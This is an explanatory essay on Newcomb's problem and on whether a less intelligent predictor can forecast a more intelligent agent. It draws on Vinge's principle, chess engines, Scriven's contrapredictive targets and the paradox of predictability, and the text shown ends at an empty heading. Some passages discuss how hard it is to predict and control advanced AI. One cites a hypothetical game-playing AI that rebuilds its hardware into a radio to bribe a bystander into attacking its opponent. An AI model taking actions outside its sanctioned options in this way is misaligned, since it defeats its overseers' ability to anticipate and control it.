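# How a less intelligent predictor can predict a more intelligent agent

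## Newcomb's problem and how accurate its predictor has to be

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. An agent, the target, makes a choice that another party, the predictor, has already forecast, and what the target gains depends on both the choice and the forecast. Writers on the problem tend to give the predictor extraordinary powers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, calls the predictor "superintelligent", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory, imagines "a superintelligence from another galaxy". Whether a predictor must be at least as clever as its target, as these descriptions suggest, depends first on how accurate it has to be. In Newcomb's problem, the required accuracy can be found with simple arithmetic.

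The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The target faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The target may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the target chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing, and then leaves the boxes alone. The target knows these rules but not the forecast.

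| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Target takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Target takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it is evidence for. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that the predictor foresaw this choice and filled the box, so a follower of the theory takes one box if the predictor is good enough. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes. The target's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so a follower of this theory takes both boxes however good the predictor is.

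Nozick defended the causal side with a parallel case in his reply to readers, printed in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a scholarly bent. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice changes the son's estimate of who his father is but not who his father is. He also warned that a clear case does not settle a hard one until somebody explains why the hard one is less clear. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both; the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up.

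### The threshold

Let R be the probability that the predictor forecasts correctly, and let it be the same whether the target takes one box or two. A one-boxer receives the million whenever the forecast is right, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of R × 1,000,000. A two-boxer receives the visible thousand for certain, and the million as well whenever the forecast is wrong, which comes to (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. For a follower of evidential decision theory, then, one-boxing is better when

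R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Moving the terms in R to one side gives 2R × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this figure themselves, and the statistician Radford Neal derives it the same way in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Over 2,000 rounds, a coin flip would be right about 1,000 times, and a predictor exactly at the threshold would be right about 1,001 times.

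| Accuracy R | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing | Better on the evidential view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | one box |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | one box |

The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. The philosopher David Lewis gave the general rule in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the accuracy has to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of university lecture notes, puts $10 in one box and $1,000 or nothing in the other, so its threshold is 0.505. If the visible box held $500,000 against the same hidden million, the predictor would have to be right more than three times in four. Lewis also allowed that r may be larger than the dollar amounts suggest,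 since a second thousand dollars is usually worth a little less than the first. But this raises the threshold only slightly, and for the usual stakes the predictor needs only a small edge over chance.

Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about how people would behave, and the table gives a reason to agree, since at 0.6 the evidential calculation already favours one box by $199,000. Nozick's remark may be better read as describing the accuracy at which the one-box argument becomes hard to resist. Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices well below that accuracy, and Neal argues that a predictor accurate enough to make them disagree could exist with present technology.

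A more radical objection is that accuracy has no bearing on the puzzle at all. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, hold that the problem runs two different games together. In one of them the predictor fixes how the forecast depends on the choice, the target sets only the probability of each choice, and one-boxing is best. In the other the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast, the target chooses independently of it, and two-boxing is best. They prove that nobody can in general play both at once. If the predictor is right more than half the time, the choice can be statistically independent of the forecast only where the target is certain to choose one particular way. This holds for a predictor that is right 51% of the time as much as for a perfect one, so they call the stipulation of perfect prediction a "red herring". (Benford had worked with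 Newcomb, who did not insist on perfection either, and who said that he would take the one box.)

Their proof does show that the predictor doesn't have to be perfect, but its accuracy still matters because a target playing the one-box game has to compare R × 1,000,000 with the alternative, and the answer changes at R = 0.5005. Neal also objects that their two-box game discards the feature that makes the problem interesting, a forecast that tends to match the choice. A forecast can be correlated with a choice without being caused by it.

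### Accuracy and predictive skill

The derivation above assumed that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Without that assumption, high overall accuracy does not necessarily favour one-boxing. Suppose that 90% of players take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for every player. It is right 90% of the time, but the $799,000 advantage for one-boxing in the row for R = 0.9 does not apply, because the predictor fills the box for everyone. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000, so a follower of evidential decision theory who knows how the predictor works takes both boxes, as a follower of causal decision theory would.

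This predictor lacks predictive skill, the extent to which a forecast varies with the actual choice. Skill can be measured as how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people who take one box, minus how often it does so for people who take two. For the constant forecast, this is 100% minus 100%, or zero. On the evidential calculation, the target should take one box when 1,000,000 times skill exceeds 1,000, or when skill exceeds 0.001. If accuracy R is the same for both groups, skill equals 2R − 1 and the condition is again R > 0.5005.

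Lewis used an equivalent test. He averaged the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers, and required the result to exceed 0.5005. A predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average is 0.5, slightly below the threshold.

Three predictors facing the same population, in which 90% take one box, show how far overall accuracy and skill can come apart:

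| Predictor | Correct overall | Skill | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts one-boxing for everybody | 90% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Picks out one two-boxer in ten and forecasts one-boxing for everybody else | 91% | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $901,000 |
| Is right about 60% of each group | 60% | 0.2 | $600,000 | $401,000 |

Correctly identifying a tenth of the two-boxers raises overall accuracy by only one percentage point, but it changes evidential decision theory's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one. The predictor with 60% accuracy makes four times as many mistakes as the one that always makes the same prediction, yet it still gives followers of the theory good reason to take one box.

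A predictor's score has to beat that of the best constant forecast, which can be high when most people in a population make the same choice. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, an online post, reports a survey of philosophers in which 19 specialists in decision theory leaned towards two boxes and 8 towards one. Forecasting two-boxing for all 27 would have been right about 70% of the time, with no information about any individual. Forecasting one-boxing for all 126 *Scientific American* readers who picked a side would have done equally well. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, not choices with real money at stake, so the real proportions may differ.

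For this reason Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, though he allows that the two accuracies could differ somewhat. He contrasts this condition with that of the philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1975 took "highly accurate" to mean accurate overall and concluded that the problem then has no determinate answer. Levi was right about that reading, because a skilled predictor and the constant forecast can both be 90% accurate overall, and evidential decision theory gives different answers for the two.

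The probabilities in the evidential calculation are the target's own. Lewis defined reliability by the target's degree of belief that the forecast will match the choice, so a skilled predictor with no reputation would decide what is in the box without giving the target any reason to take only one box. That belief usually comes from a long record of success, but the record has to include correct forecasts about people who took one box and people who took both.

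A target might try to avoid being predicted by tossing a coin. Nozick stipulated that if the predictor foresees the target leaving the choice to chance, it leaves the opaque box empty. Aaronson's version doesn't need this rule, and its predictor only has to know the probability p that the target will one-box, not how the coin will land. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, so the target's expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. If the target tosses a fair coin, the prediction matches the choice only half the time, but the target expects $500,500, about half of what it would get by always one-boxing.

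### What "more intelligent" means

The predictor's intelligence does not appear in this arithmetic. Nozick's predictor was more modest than the versions that followed. He let readers imagine it as God, or as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of the chooser's brain to check a theory of human psychology. The student might be no more intelligent than the chooser, but he has measurements that the chooser lacks.

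To keep things of that sort apart from intelligence, call one agent more intelligent than another if it is better at finding good actions across many tasks when both have equal time, data and computing power. A predictor and a target seldom have equal shares of these. A predictor's advantage is anything other than intelligence that helps the predictor, and there are at least six:

- Time: the predictor can spend a week on a choice that the target makes in a minute.
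- Computing power: the predictor can carry out calculations too large for the target.
- Records: the predictor knows what the target did in similar situations before.
- A view of internal states: the predictor can inspect the brain, or the artificial neural network, that will produce the choice.
- Control of inputs: the predictor settles what the target sees and which options are open.
- Acting first: the predictor makes a move that the target then has to take as given.

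An agent can be more capable than another in most ways and still be worse at one particular task. Forecasting a single choice between two options is a narrow task, and a person whose sister is better at arguing than he is may still know which dish she will order. The claim to be tested is that a predictor who is less intelligent overall can forecast a more intelligent target with real skill, given enough of the advantages above.

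A commenter on Aaronson's post similarly argued that the predictor only has to foresee which box the target will pick, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for this. Aaronson disagreed, replying that a person can decide to base the choice on any memory or feeling, so whoever can predict that one choice should be able to predict all the rest.

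## The argument that a predictor must be as intelligent as its target

The argument that a predictor must be as intelligent as its target rests largely on Vinge's principle, the claim that one cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than oneself in some domain will do there. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge recalls this in a passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about the safety of advanced AI. An author can call a character brilliant, but can't write down the plan a cleverer person would devise without devising it first.

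### Deep Blue's moves

The standard example, in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5 according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. The argument runs:

1. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue's could play as well as Deep Blue, by making the moves that they foresaw.
2. No human can play as well as Deep Blue.
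3. Therefore no human can foresee every move of Deep Blue's.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Deep Blue's programmers had to accept it. By building a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its moves. Kasparov came close to refuting the claim that no human can play as well as the program, but programs have since become far stronger than human players. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the Elo rating of AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, at about 3,500 and a grandmaster's at about 2,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower than their opponent can expect to score about 0.3% of the available points.

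Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument to any superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. This argument infers equal intelligence from the ability to make the same decisions, an inference the chess argument doesn't need. Someone who could foresee Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, but whether they would also be as smart depends on how they obtained the moves.

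### Partial foresight

To copy Deep Blue, a forecaster must know what move it would make in every position that comes up in her own game. If she is right 90% of the time and her errors are independent, her chance of naming every move in a 40-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. When she is wrong, she plays a different move, and a single bad move can lose the game. She could therefore lose regularly to Deep Blue while forecasting 90% of its moves, so the argument rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, though he expects its limits to be tightest for very advanced systems in novel domains.

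An experiment with AlphaZero suggests how often weaker players can find a stronger player's move. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters looked for the best move in a set of chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's choice counted as correct. At first they matched its move in 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of the puzzles. After learning from AlphaZero's play, they matched it in 42%, 58%, 42% and 44%. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The samples are small, since no grandmaster saw more than 48 puzzles, and looking for the best move is a slightly different task from predicting AlphaZero's. But the puzzles were also filtered for complexity, so agreement in ordinary positions is probably higher. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

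A target that is stronger overall may also have weak spots. After the go program AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for machine play that is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat. A player who exploits such a flaw knows how the machine will reply in one kind of position, though the machine may outplay them in most others.

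The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs far less foresight than a grandmaster, since an accuracy of 55% is already well above the threshold. The copying step in the Deep Blue argument also does not work here. Copying Deep Blue's predicted moves would give someone an ability that no human has, whereas copying a predicted choice to take one box requires only an ability that a child has. At most, the predictor learns which of two options a cleverer agent favours.

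### Forecasts with a machine's help

Arbital limits the principle to forecasts made "without machine aid". A reader commenting below the article explains that this limit matters because a person could, in principle, carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and find its exact move. The commenter admits this would take infeasibly long. A person with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer can find the move before her turn is over. Yampolskiy remarks that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide on every turn, but they could have found out for any position by running the program on it.

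The person with the copy plays as well as Deep Blue, so the argument's first premise is true of her. But she may know nothing about chess beyond the rules, and compared on equal resources, she is no better at chess than she was before. Yampolskiy's inference that a predictor must be as smart as its target if it makes the same decisions therefore fails. Running the target may take a lot of time or computing power, but it requires no skill at what the target does.

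A defender of the principle could answer that the predictor is the person and the program together, and that this pair is as good at chess as Deep Blue. But this counts whatever helps the predictor as part of the predictor's intelligence, which makes the principle true by definition. A beginner with a copy of Deep Blue can still fill or empty the boxes correctly.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecaster who cannot predict a stronger agent's next action may still be able to predict the outcome. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict the friend's turns but is confident that they will arrive, because the friend wants to get there and knows the roads. Arbital calls this condition Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's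 exact actions and more sure of their outcome as the agent becomes more capable.

Arbital illustrates the condition with an imaginary opponent. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human player writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves, she could give each of them 5% and be well calibrated, meaning that moves she rates at 5% are played 5% of the time. She then plays RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random using the probabilities she would have written down for Deep Blue in that position. She assigns the same probabilities to the next move against both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

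She should also draw different conclusions from a surprising move by each opponent. Deep Blue plays a move only if its search rates that move above all the others. If it makes a move she thought very unlikely, its search has probably found something she missed, and she should expect to do worse than she thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has randomly drawn a move she had good reason to rate low, and her prospects improve. These beliefs are consistent because she lacks the computing power to follow her probabilities move by move to the end of the game. Her forecast of the next move therefore leaves out part of what she knows about Deep Blue.

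Depending on the target, a choice between one box and two may be as easy to predict as the arrival at the airport or as hard to predict as a turn at a junction. If the predictor knows that the target wants money and accepts the evidential calculation, it can infer that the target will one-box, however intelligent the target is. But a target that is still weighing evidential against causal decision theory may choose based on reasoning that the predictor can't follow.

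Yudkowsky also points out that a weak chess player would make the same forecast for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, since in both cases the weak player can only guess the best move. Any predictor that works by asking what the best choice is would likewise make the same forecast for every target. It would have no predictive skill in Newcomb's problem, because telling one-boxers from two-boxers requires information about the individual target.

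### Intelligence and predictability in general

In the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They argue that a more intelligent system is harder to predict because it uses better methods of prediction itself, and that a system whose actions a less intelligent one can easily foresee is arguably not so intelligent.

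They support this by arguing that no intelligent agent can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before going through it, because the result depends on how the agent weighs reasons. A sufficiently intelligent agent can run any procedure much simpler than itself. If such a procedure could predict with certainty whether the agent would do something harmful, the agent could run it and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. Since that is impossible, no such procedure exists.

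Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves name the main ways around the argument:

- It concerns certainty. People often foresee their own choices with high probability, such as not having ice cream for dinner, and the authors grant that the argument does not touch probabilistic forecasts.
- It concerns self-prediction. An outsider who knew a person's brain states in enough detail could in principle foretell whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. The same method would not help the person, because it takes far more computing than simply deciding.
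- It requires the procedure to be simpler than the agent. A "stupid but complex" predictor would escape, though they regard its existence as pure stipulation. A larger computer running a copy of Deep Blue comes close to being one, at least within chess.

They also reply to the appeal to probability with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. By this theorem, any system that controls another well must contain a model of it. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI and might need predicting just as much. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants to keep such an AI under control at all times, but Newcomb's predictor has an easier job because it has to forecast only one choice.

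Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. A method that fails for some programs may still work for the one in question. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that no general method can identify the programs that behave like calculators either, yet engineers build reliable calculators. The theorem also applies to predictors of every level of intelligence, so it does not favour a more intelligent predictor over a less intelligent one.

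Greater intelligence sometimes makes a target easier to forecast. When Deep Blue can safely recapture a queen, a beginner can predict that it will, but would be less sure of another beginner, who might miss the move. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect noughts and crosses player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. It adds that a program less competent than a human may still be unpredictable if it searches among moves that humans rarely consider. How hard a target is to forecast seems to depend less on its intelligence than on how hard the best action is to find.

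### Where the principle holds

Vinge's principle still holds in a rich domain where many options are open and the forecaster has no access to the target. Arbital imagines showing people of the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They could understand cooling a house with river water, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. A forecaster in their position cannot list the target's action among the possibilities, so a low threshold for accuracy does not help. The post about AlphaZero reports that most of the program's chess moves make sense to experts, but replies to the post note that go looks different, and that superhuman play may become stranger as the space of strategies grows.

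Newcomb's problem is a choice between two options only if something prevents the target from finding others. Arbital describes a perfect noughts-and-crosses player that might turn its own transistors into a radio and offer a bystander money to punch its opponent. Some of Gardner's readers also proposed cheating in Newcomb's problem. A predictor that has considered only whether the target will take one box or two has not predicted what it will do if it finds a third option.

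Each of the predictor's advantages removes a different assumption of the argument:

| Advantage | Assumption that it removes |
|---|---|
| Time | The forecaster has to answer as quickly as the target chooses |
| Computing power | The forecaster works out the choice by its own thinking |
| Records | The forecaster has to find the best action in order to foresee the target's action |
| A view of internal states | The forecaster sees the situation but nothing of the process that produces the choice |
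| Control of inputs | The domain is rich and the target's options are open |
| Acting first | The forecaster has to keep up with the target move after move |

Newcomb's predictor has to act on its forecast only once, whereas a forecaster who gains an advantage over Deep Blue from one correct guess still has to face its next move.

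## Targets that try to prove the prediction wrong

Vinge's principle concerns targets that are hard to predict because they are clever, but a target can also be hard to predict because it tries to be. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a target contrapredictive if it cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything it could gain by choosing on the merits. He thinks such motives are common in cards, business, love and war. He argues that nobody can rationally predict a contrapredictive target's choice, whatever their intelligence or computing power, if the target has the same information as the predictor and enough time to use it.

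The philosopher Scriven began with forecasts that defeat themselves once people hear them, but he noticed that a forecast can also defeat itself without being announced. An insurance agent who turns down a driver with a bad record shows that he expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care and prove him wrong. A target that can work out the forecast can defy it even if the predictor gives no sign at all.

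### Scriven's proof

The target has to take one of n options, where n is at least two, and the predictor has to infer which one from a body of information. Scriven sets three conditions:

1. The target chooses rationally, so as to maximise its expected utility, and is able to take any of the options.
2. The target is contrapredictive. The extra utility it gets from taking an option that the predictor did not forecast is larger than the gap between its best and worst options when the forecast is right. If the options are worth $50 and $10, for example, surprise has to be worth more than $40, so that even the $10 option taken by surprise beats the $50 option taken as forecast.
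3. The target knows what information the predictor has, and it can calculate whatever follows from this about its own choice before it has to choose.

Suppose the information implies a true forecast, for example that the target will take the first option. The predictor is rational and accepts the information, so it forecasts the first option. The target does the same calculation and learns the forecast. It values surprise more than any difference between the options, so it takes another one, which makes the forecast false and contradicts the assumption. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none.

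A predictor gains nothing by reversing its forecast when the target can duplicate its reasoning and do the opposite of what it predicts. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson's 1966 reply to Scriven, explains that however many times the predictor reverses itself, it must settle on a final forecast, and the target duplicates and defies that one.

The proof covers only forecasts that the predictor has grounds to trust, so a lucky guess could still be correct. Also, if the target has two options and two predictors forecast different ones, one predictor will be right whatever the target does.

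A target that can't work out the forecast can choose at random instead. If it picks among n options with equal probability, the predictor is right only 1/n of the time. Scriven suggests using a quantum device, though he thinks a person can improvise a mental or physical procedure that works about as well as a roulette wheel. Compared with working out the forecast and doing something else, randomising loses 1/n of the value of surprise, which is half with two options and a tenth with ten.

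The target can therefore gain by adding options. In Scriven's cold-war example, the Soviet Union may attack either of two American cities, and the United States has a 75% chance of stopping the attack if it concentrates its missiles at the right one. The defence succeeds 37.5% of the time (50% × 75%). If the Soviet Union adds three more cities to its list, this falls to 15% (20% × 75%). A target in Newcomb's problem has only two options, but tossing a fair coin still limits the predictor to 50% accuracy, just short of the 50.05% it needs. The coin also works against a predictor that runs a copy of the target, as long as the copy can't reproduce the toss.

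### When the target misjudges the predictor

Scriven himself describes a case in which the predictor can succeed. The target wrongly believes it knows all of the predictor's information, and the information it thinks the predictor has implies a definite forecast. A predictor that knows enough to foresee this mistake can also foresee the target's choice.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the target thinks the predictor knows only that the target took one box last time. The target concludes that the predictor has forecast one-boxing, so it defiantly takes both boxes. If the predictor also knows that the target tends to be defiant and holds this mistaken belief, it correctly forecasts two-boxing. The predictor may be less intelligent than the target, but it needs a piece of information that the target doesn't know it has.

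A target can also fail to defy the prediction by overrating the predictor. If it expects a subtle predictor to have allowed for its defiance, it may conclude that the forecast is two-boxing and take one box to prove it wrong. If the target also took one box last time, a crude predictor that forecast a repeat of that choice would be right. Its success would be luck rather than skill, unless it could tell which targets would overrate it.

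Hidden information tends to lose its value with use. Once the predictor acts on it, the target may notice that it has been guessing the forecast wrongly, and then guess better or start to randomise. Scriven advises a predictor with secret data to save them for an occasion when the gain is very large. A predictor with an unexplained skill has the same problem, because the skill works only as long as the target doesn't understand it. But Scriven grants that the target may know the predictor is reliable and still be unable to escape it. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where a long public record can convince the target that the predictor is good without revealing the current forecast.

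### The Compatibility Premise

Scriven's conclusion holds only if the predictor fails despite having everything it could need. If it lacked data or time, its failure would show only that it was the wrong predictor for this target. Lewis and Richardson point out that the proof therefore needs a predictor with perfect data, error-free calculation and enough time to finish. The target also needs all three, because otherwise it can't duplicate the forecast.

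Even if the predictor and the target both have perfect data and calculate without error, it may be impossible for both to have enough time. The predictor has to account for the target's calculation, and the target has to duplicate the predictor's, so each needs more time the more the other calculates. Scriven takes for granted that some pair of time limits would let both finish, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

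They draw the two possibilities as diagrams. The horizontal axis shows how much calculation the target can do, and the vertical axis shows how much the predictor can do. Each point pairs one target with one predictor. The predictor finishes at points that are high enough, and the target finishes at points far enough to the right. In the first diagram, these regions overlap in the upper right, where both can do a great deal of calculation, and the premise is true. In the second, the regions never meet, so at every point at least one party fails to finish.

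The second diagram can arise if, for example, the predictor needs two hours of calculation for every hour the target has, and the target needs one and a half hours for every hour the predictor has.

| Target has | Predictor has | Predictor needs | Target needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours | 36 hours | Only the predictor finishes, and its forecast is right |
| 40 hours | 24 hours | 80 hours | 36 hours | Only the target finishes, and the predictor has to guess |
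| 20 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | 36 hours | Neither finishes, and the predictor has to guess |
| 40 hours | 100 hours | 80 hours | 150 hours | Only the predictor finishes, and its forecast is right |

If the target has T hours and the predictor has P, the predictor finishes only if P is at least 2T, and the target finishes only if T is at least 1.5P. They can't both finish, because P would then have to be at least 3P, which is impossible for any positive number of hours. In general, when each party needs time in proportion to what the other has, both can finish only if the product of the two rates is at most one. At least one party would then have to complete the other's calculation in no more time than the other took. It can't do that if it has to repeat every step and then do work of its own.

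Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the premise, and they take Scriven's own proof as a reason to reject it. A predictor that has perfect data, makes no mistakes and finishes its calculation should not arrive at a false forecast, so if the premise leads to that result, the premise is probably false.

They think the premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough" has two meanings. It can mean that for any given target, some predictor can do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some target can. It can also mean that the two can do enough against each other, which does not follow from the first meaning. They compare this with an arms race in which each of two countries may be able to arm itself until it feels safe against the other's present forces, yet there may be no pair of armament levels at which both feel safe.

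Scriven could instead suppose that the target is unlimited, meaning that it can delay its choice until it has either duplicated the forecast or found that the predictor can't finish. Such a target would be unpredictable, because it could always outlast the predictor. Lewis and Richardson answer that if a target can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If an unlimited target met an unlimited predictor and either one finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither would ever finish. An unlimited target would therefore have to be able to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle. They allow a target's limit to be as high as anyone likes, but for every such limit there can be a predictor with a higher one.

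The contest between a hostile target and its predictor therefore depends on how long each can calculate compared with how long each needs. Greater intelligence reduces the time needed. A more intelligent target may find a quicker way to duplicate the forecast, but a less intelligent predictor can compensate with faster machines or more time, which it often has because it can start earlier. If neither finishes, the target only needs to avoid being guessed, which it can do by tossing a coin.

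### The paradox of predictability

Later work on Scriven's problem, known as the paradox of predictability, starts from a simpler case in which the target sees the forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone predicting which light will flash has to enter the forecast into the box, which then flashes the other colour. The box is easy to build and obeys deterministic laws. It seems that a predictor who knew those laws and the whole past should be able to foresee everything, including the colour, yet every forecast it enters turns out false.

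Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the difficulty in a few equations. The predictor writes down P, which is 0 or 1, and the target then chooses A, which is also 0 or 1. The prediction is right if P = A. A target that sees the forecast and defies it chooses A = not-P, so a right prediction would need P = not-P, which has no solution. The predictor can still know what the target will do. If it writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution, then everybody, including the predictor, knows that the target will choose 1. But the predictor can't write 1 instead, because the target would then choose 0.

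A predictor outside the universe would avoid this problem because the target could not react to its forecast. That predictor could foresee that the predictor inside writes 0 and that the target then chooses 1. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the paradox arises because the forecast of a predictor inside the world is a physical event that can affect the outcome it predicts.

Rummens and Cuypers also reject Lewis and Richardson's 1966 view that the amount of calculation decides whether the predictor succeeds. Their objection is convincing when the target sees the forecast, since doing the opposite takes almost no calculation. Ismael agrees that a predictor forced to reveal its forecast to such a target will fail however much time or computing power it has, because the forecast comes before the choice in the chain of causes. But if the target has to work out the forecast itself, and each calculation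 takes a finite time, Rummens and Cuypers accept that the outcome depends on the particular predictor and target. This is close to Lewis and Richardson's view, which holds for secret forecasts but not for revealed ones.

They add that an extremely fast predictor could win by waiting until the target has no time left to react, which hardly counts as prediction. Newcomb's predictor has to fill the box or leave it empty before the choice begins. It could do this just before the choice, though, and a target interested only in the money would face the same payoffs.

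Ismael goes further and doubts that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. However much it learns about the past, something it does not know about may still arrive and change the outcome. To rule this out, it would have to know that its information covers everything there is, and no part of the universe can know that. Lewis and Richardson had granted both parties perfect data, so on her view their contest is between idealised players. Her doubt makes little difference to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can be wrong nearly half the time. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, also observes that a predictor can forecast well despite small gaps in its data. If a device flashes green whenever a lever is within a certain range, for example, a predictor could foresee the colour from a rough measurement of the lever's position.

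The philosopher Victor Gijsbers instead traces the paradox to the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Takács reports and defends this diagnosis in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Alan Turing proved that no program can always answer the question correctly. If one could, a second program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Gijsbers argues in the same way that if a target can run a predictor's forecasting procedure, that procedure will fail for some target. He thinks this holds even if nobody reveals the forecast and even if the predictor is outside the universe.

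His argument makes the case against perfect prediction more general, but it does little to weaken Lewis and Richardson's 1966 conclusion. They had already accepted that for every predictor there is some target that can defy it, but denied that any one target can defy every predictor. Gijsbers's target also has to run the predictor's procedure to the end. If the target must choose within a million steps, it can't finish a procedure that takes two million, and a predictor with that much computing power can run the target up to its deadline and see what it does.

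In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Rummens replies to Gijsbers. He accepts that the halting-problem example is technically correct but denies that it explains every version of the paradox, because when the prediction is revealed to the agent, anyone outside can calculate exactly what will happen. He also thinks the example's conditions are too artificial for us to learn much from it about dealings between people. Ismael raises a similar objection to the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people cannot foresee their own decisions. Ismael argues that the explanation needs no limit on computing, because a person who had simulated their own decision could use the result as a reason to decide otherwise.

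### Keeping the forecast secret

A predictor inside the world can thus correctly forecast what a hostile target will do, provided that it keeps the forecast to itself. Takács thinks the paradox shows a deep limit on prediction, but she accepts that such forecasts are possible when the target is not the predictor itself. In her example, the predictor forecasts how a man called Jacob will vote and posts him the forecast in a letter that he opens only after voting.

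Newcomb's predictor has a harder task than the letter-writer because it has to act on its forecast before the target chooses. Scriven's insurance agent also acted on his forecast, and so revealed it. The opaque box lets the predictor commit the money without showing what it expects, but Rummens notes that a predictor who makes any use of a secret forecast in dealing with the target risks revealing it. A target that could weigh the box, or find out whether the predictor had withdrawn a million dollars that morning, would know the forecast without doing any calculation.

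The predictor may also need to hide its data and method, since a target that knows both can work out the forecast if it has enough time. Gathering the data can also warn the target. Ideally, a predictor would have what the philosopher Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", through which it could learn about the target without affecting it. Rummens and Cuypers argue that no physical predictor can have a perfect one, though for many purposes the disturbance is negligible. An astronomer can ignore the effect of her calculations on Jupiter's orbit, but a predictor that interviews its target has to be more careful.

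### What a Newcomb target gains by surprise

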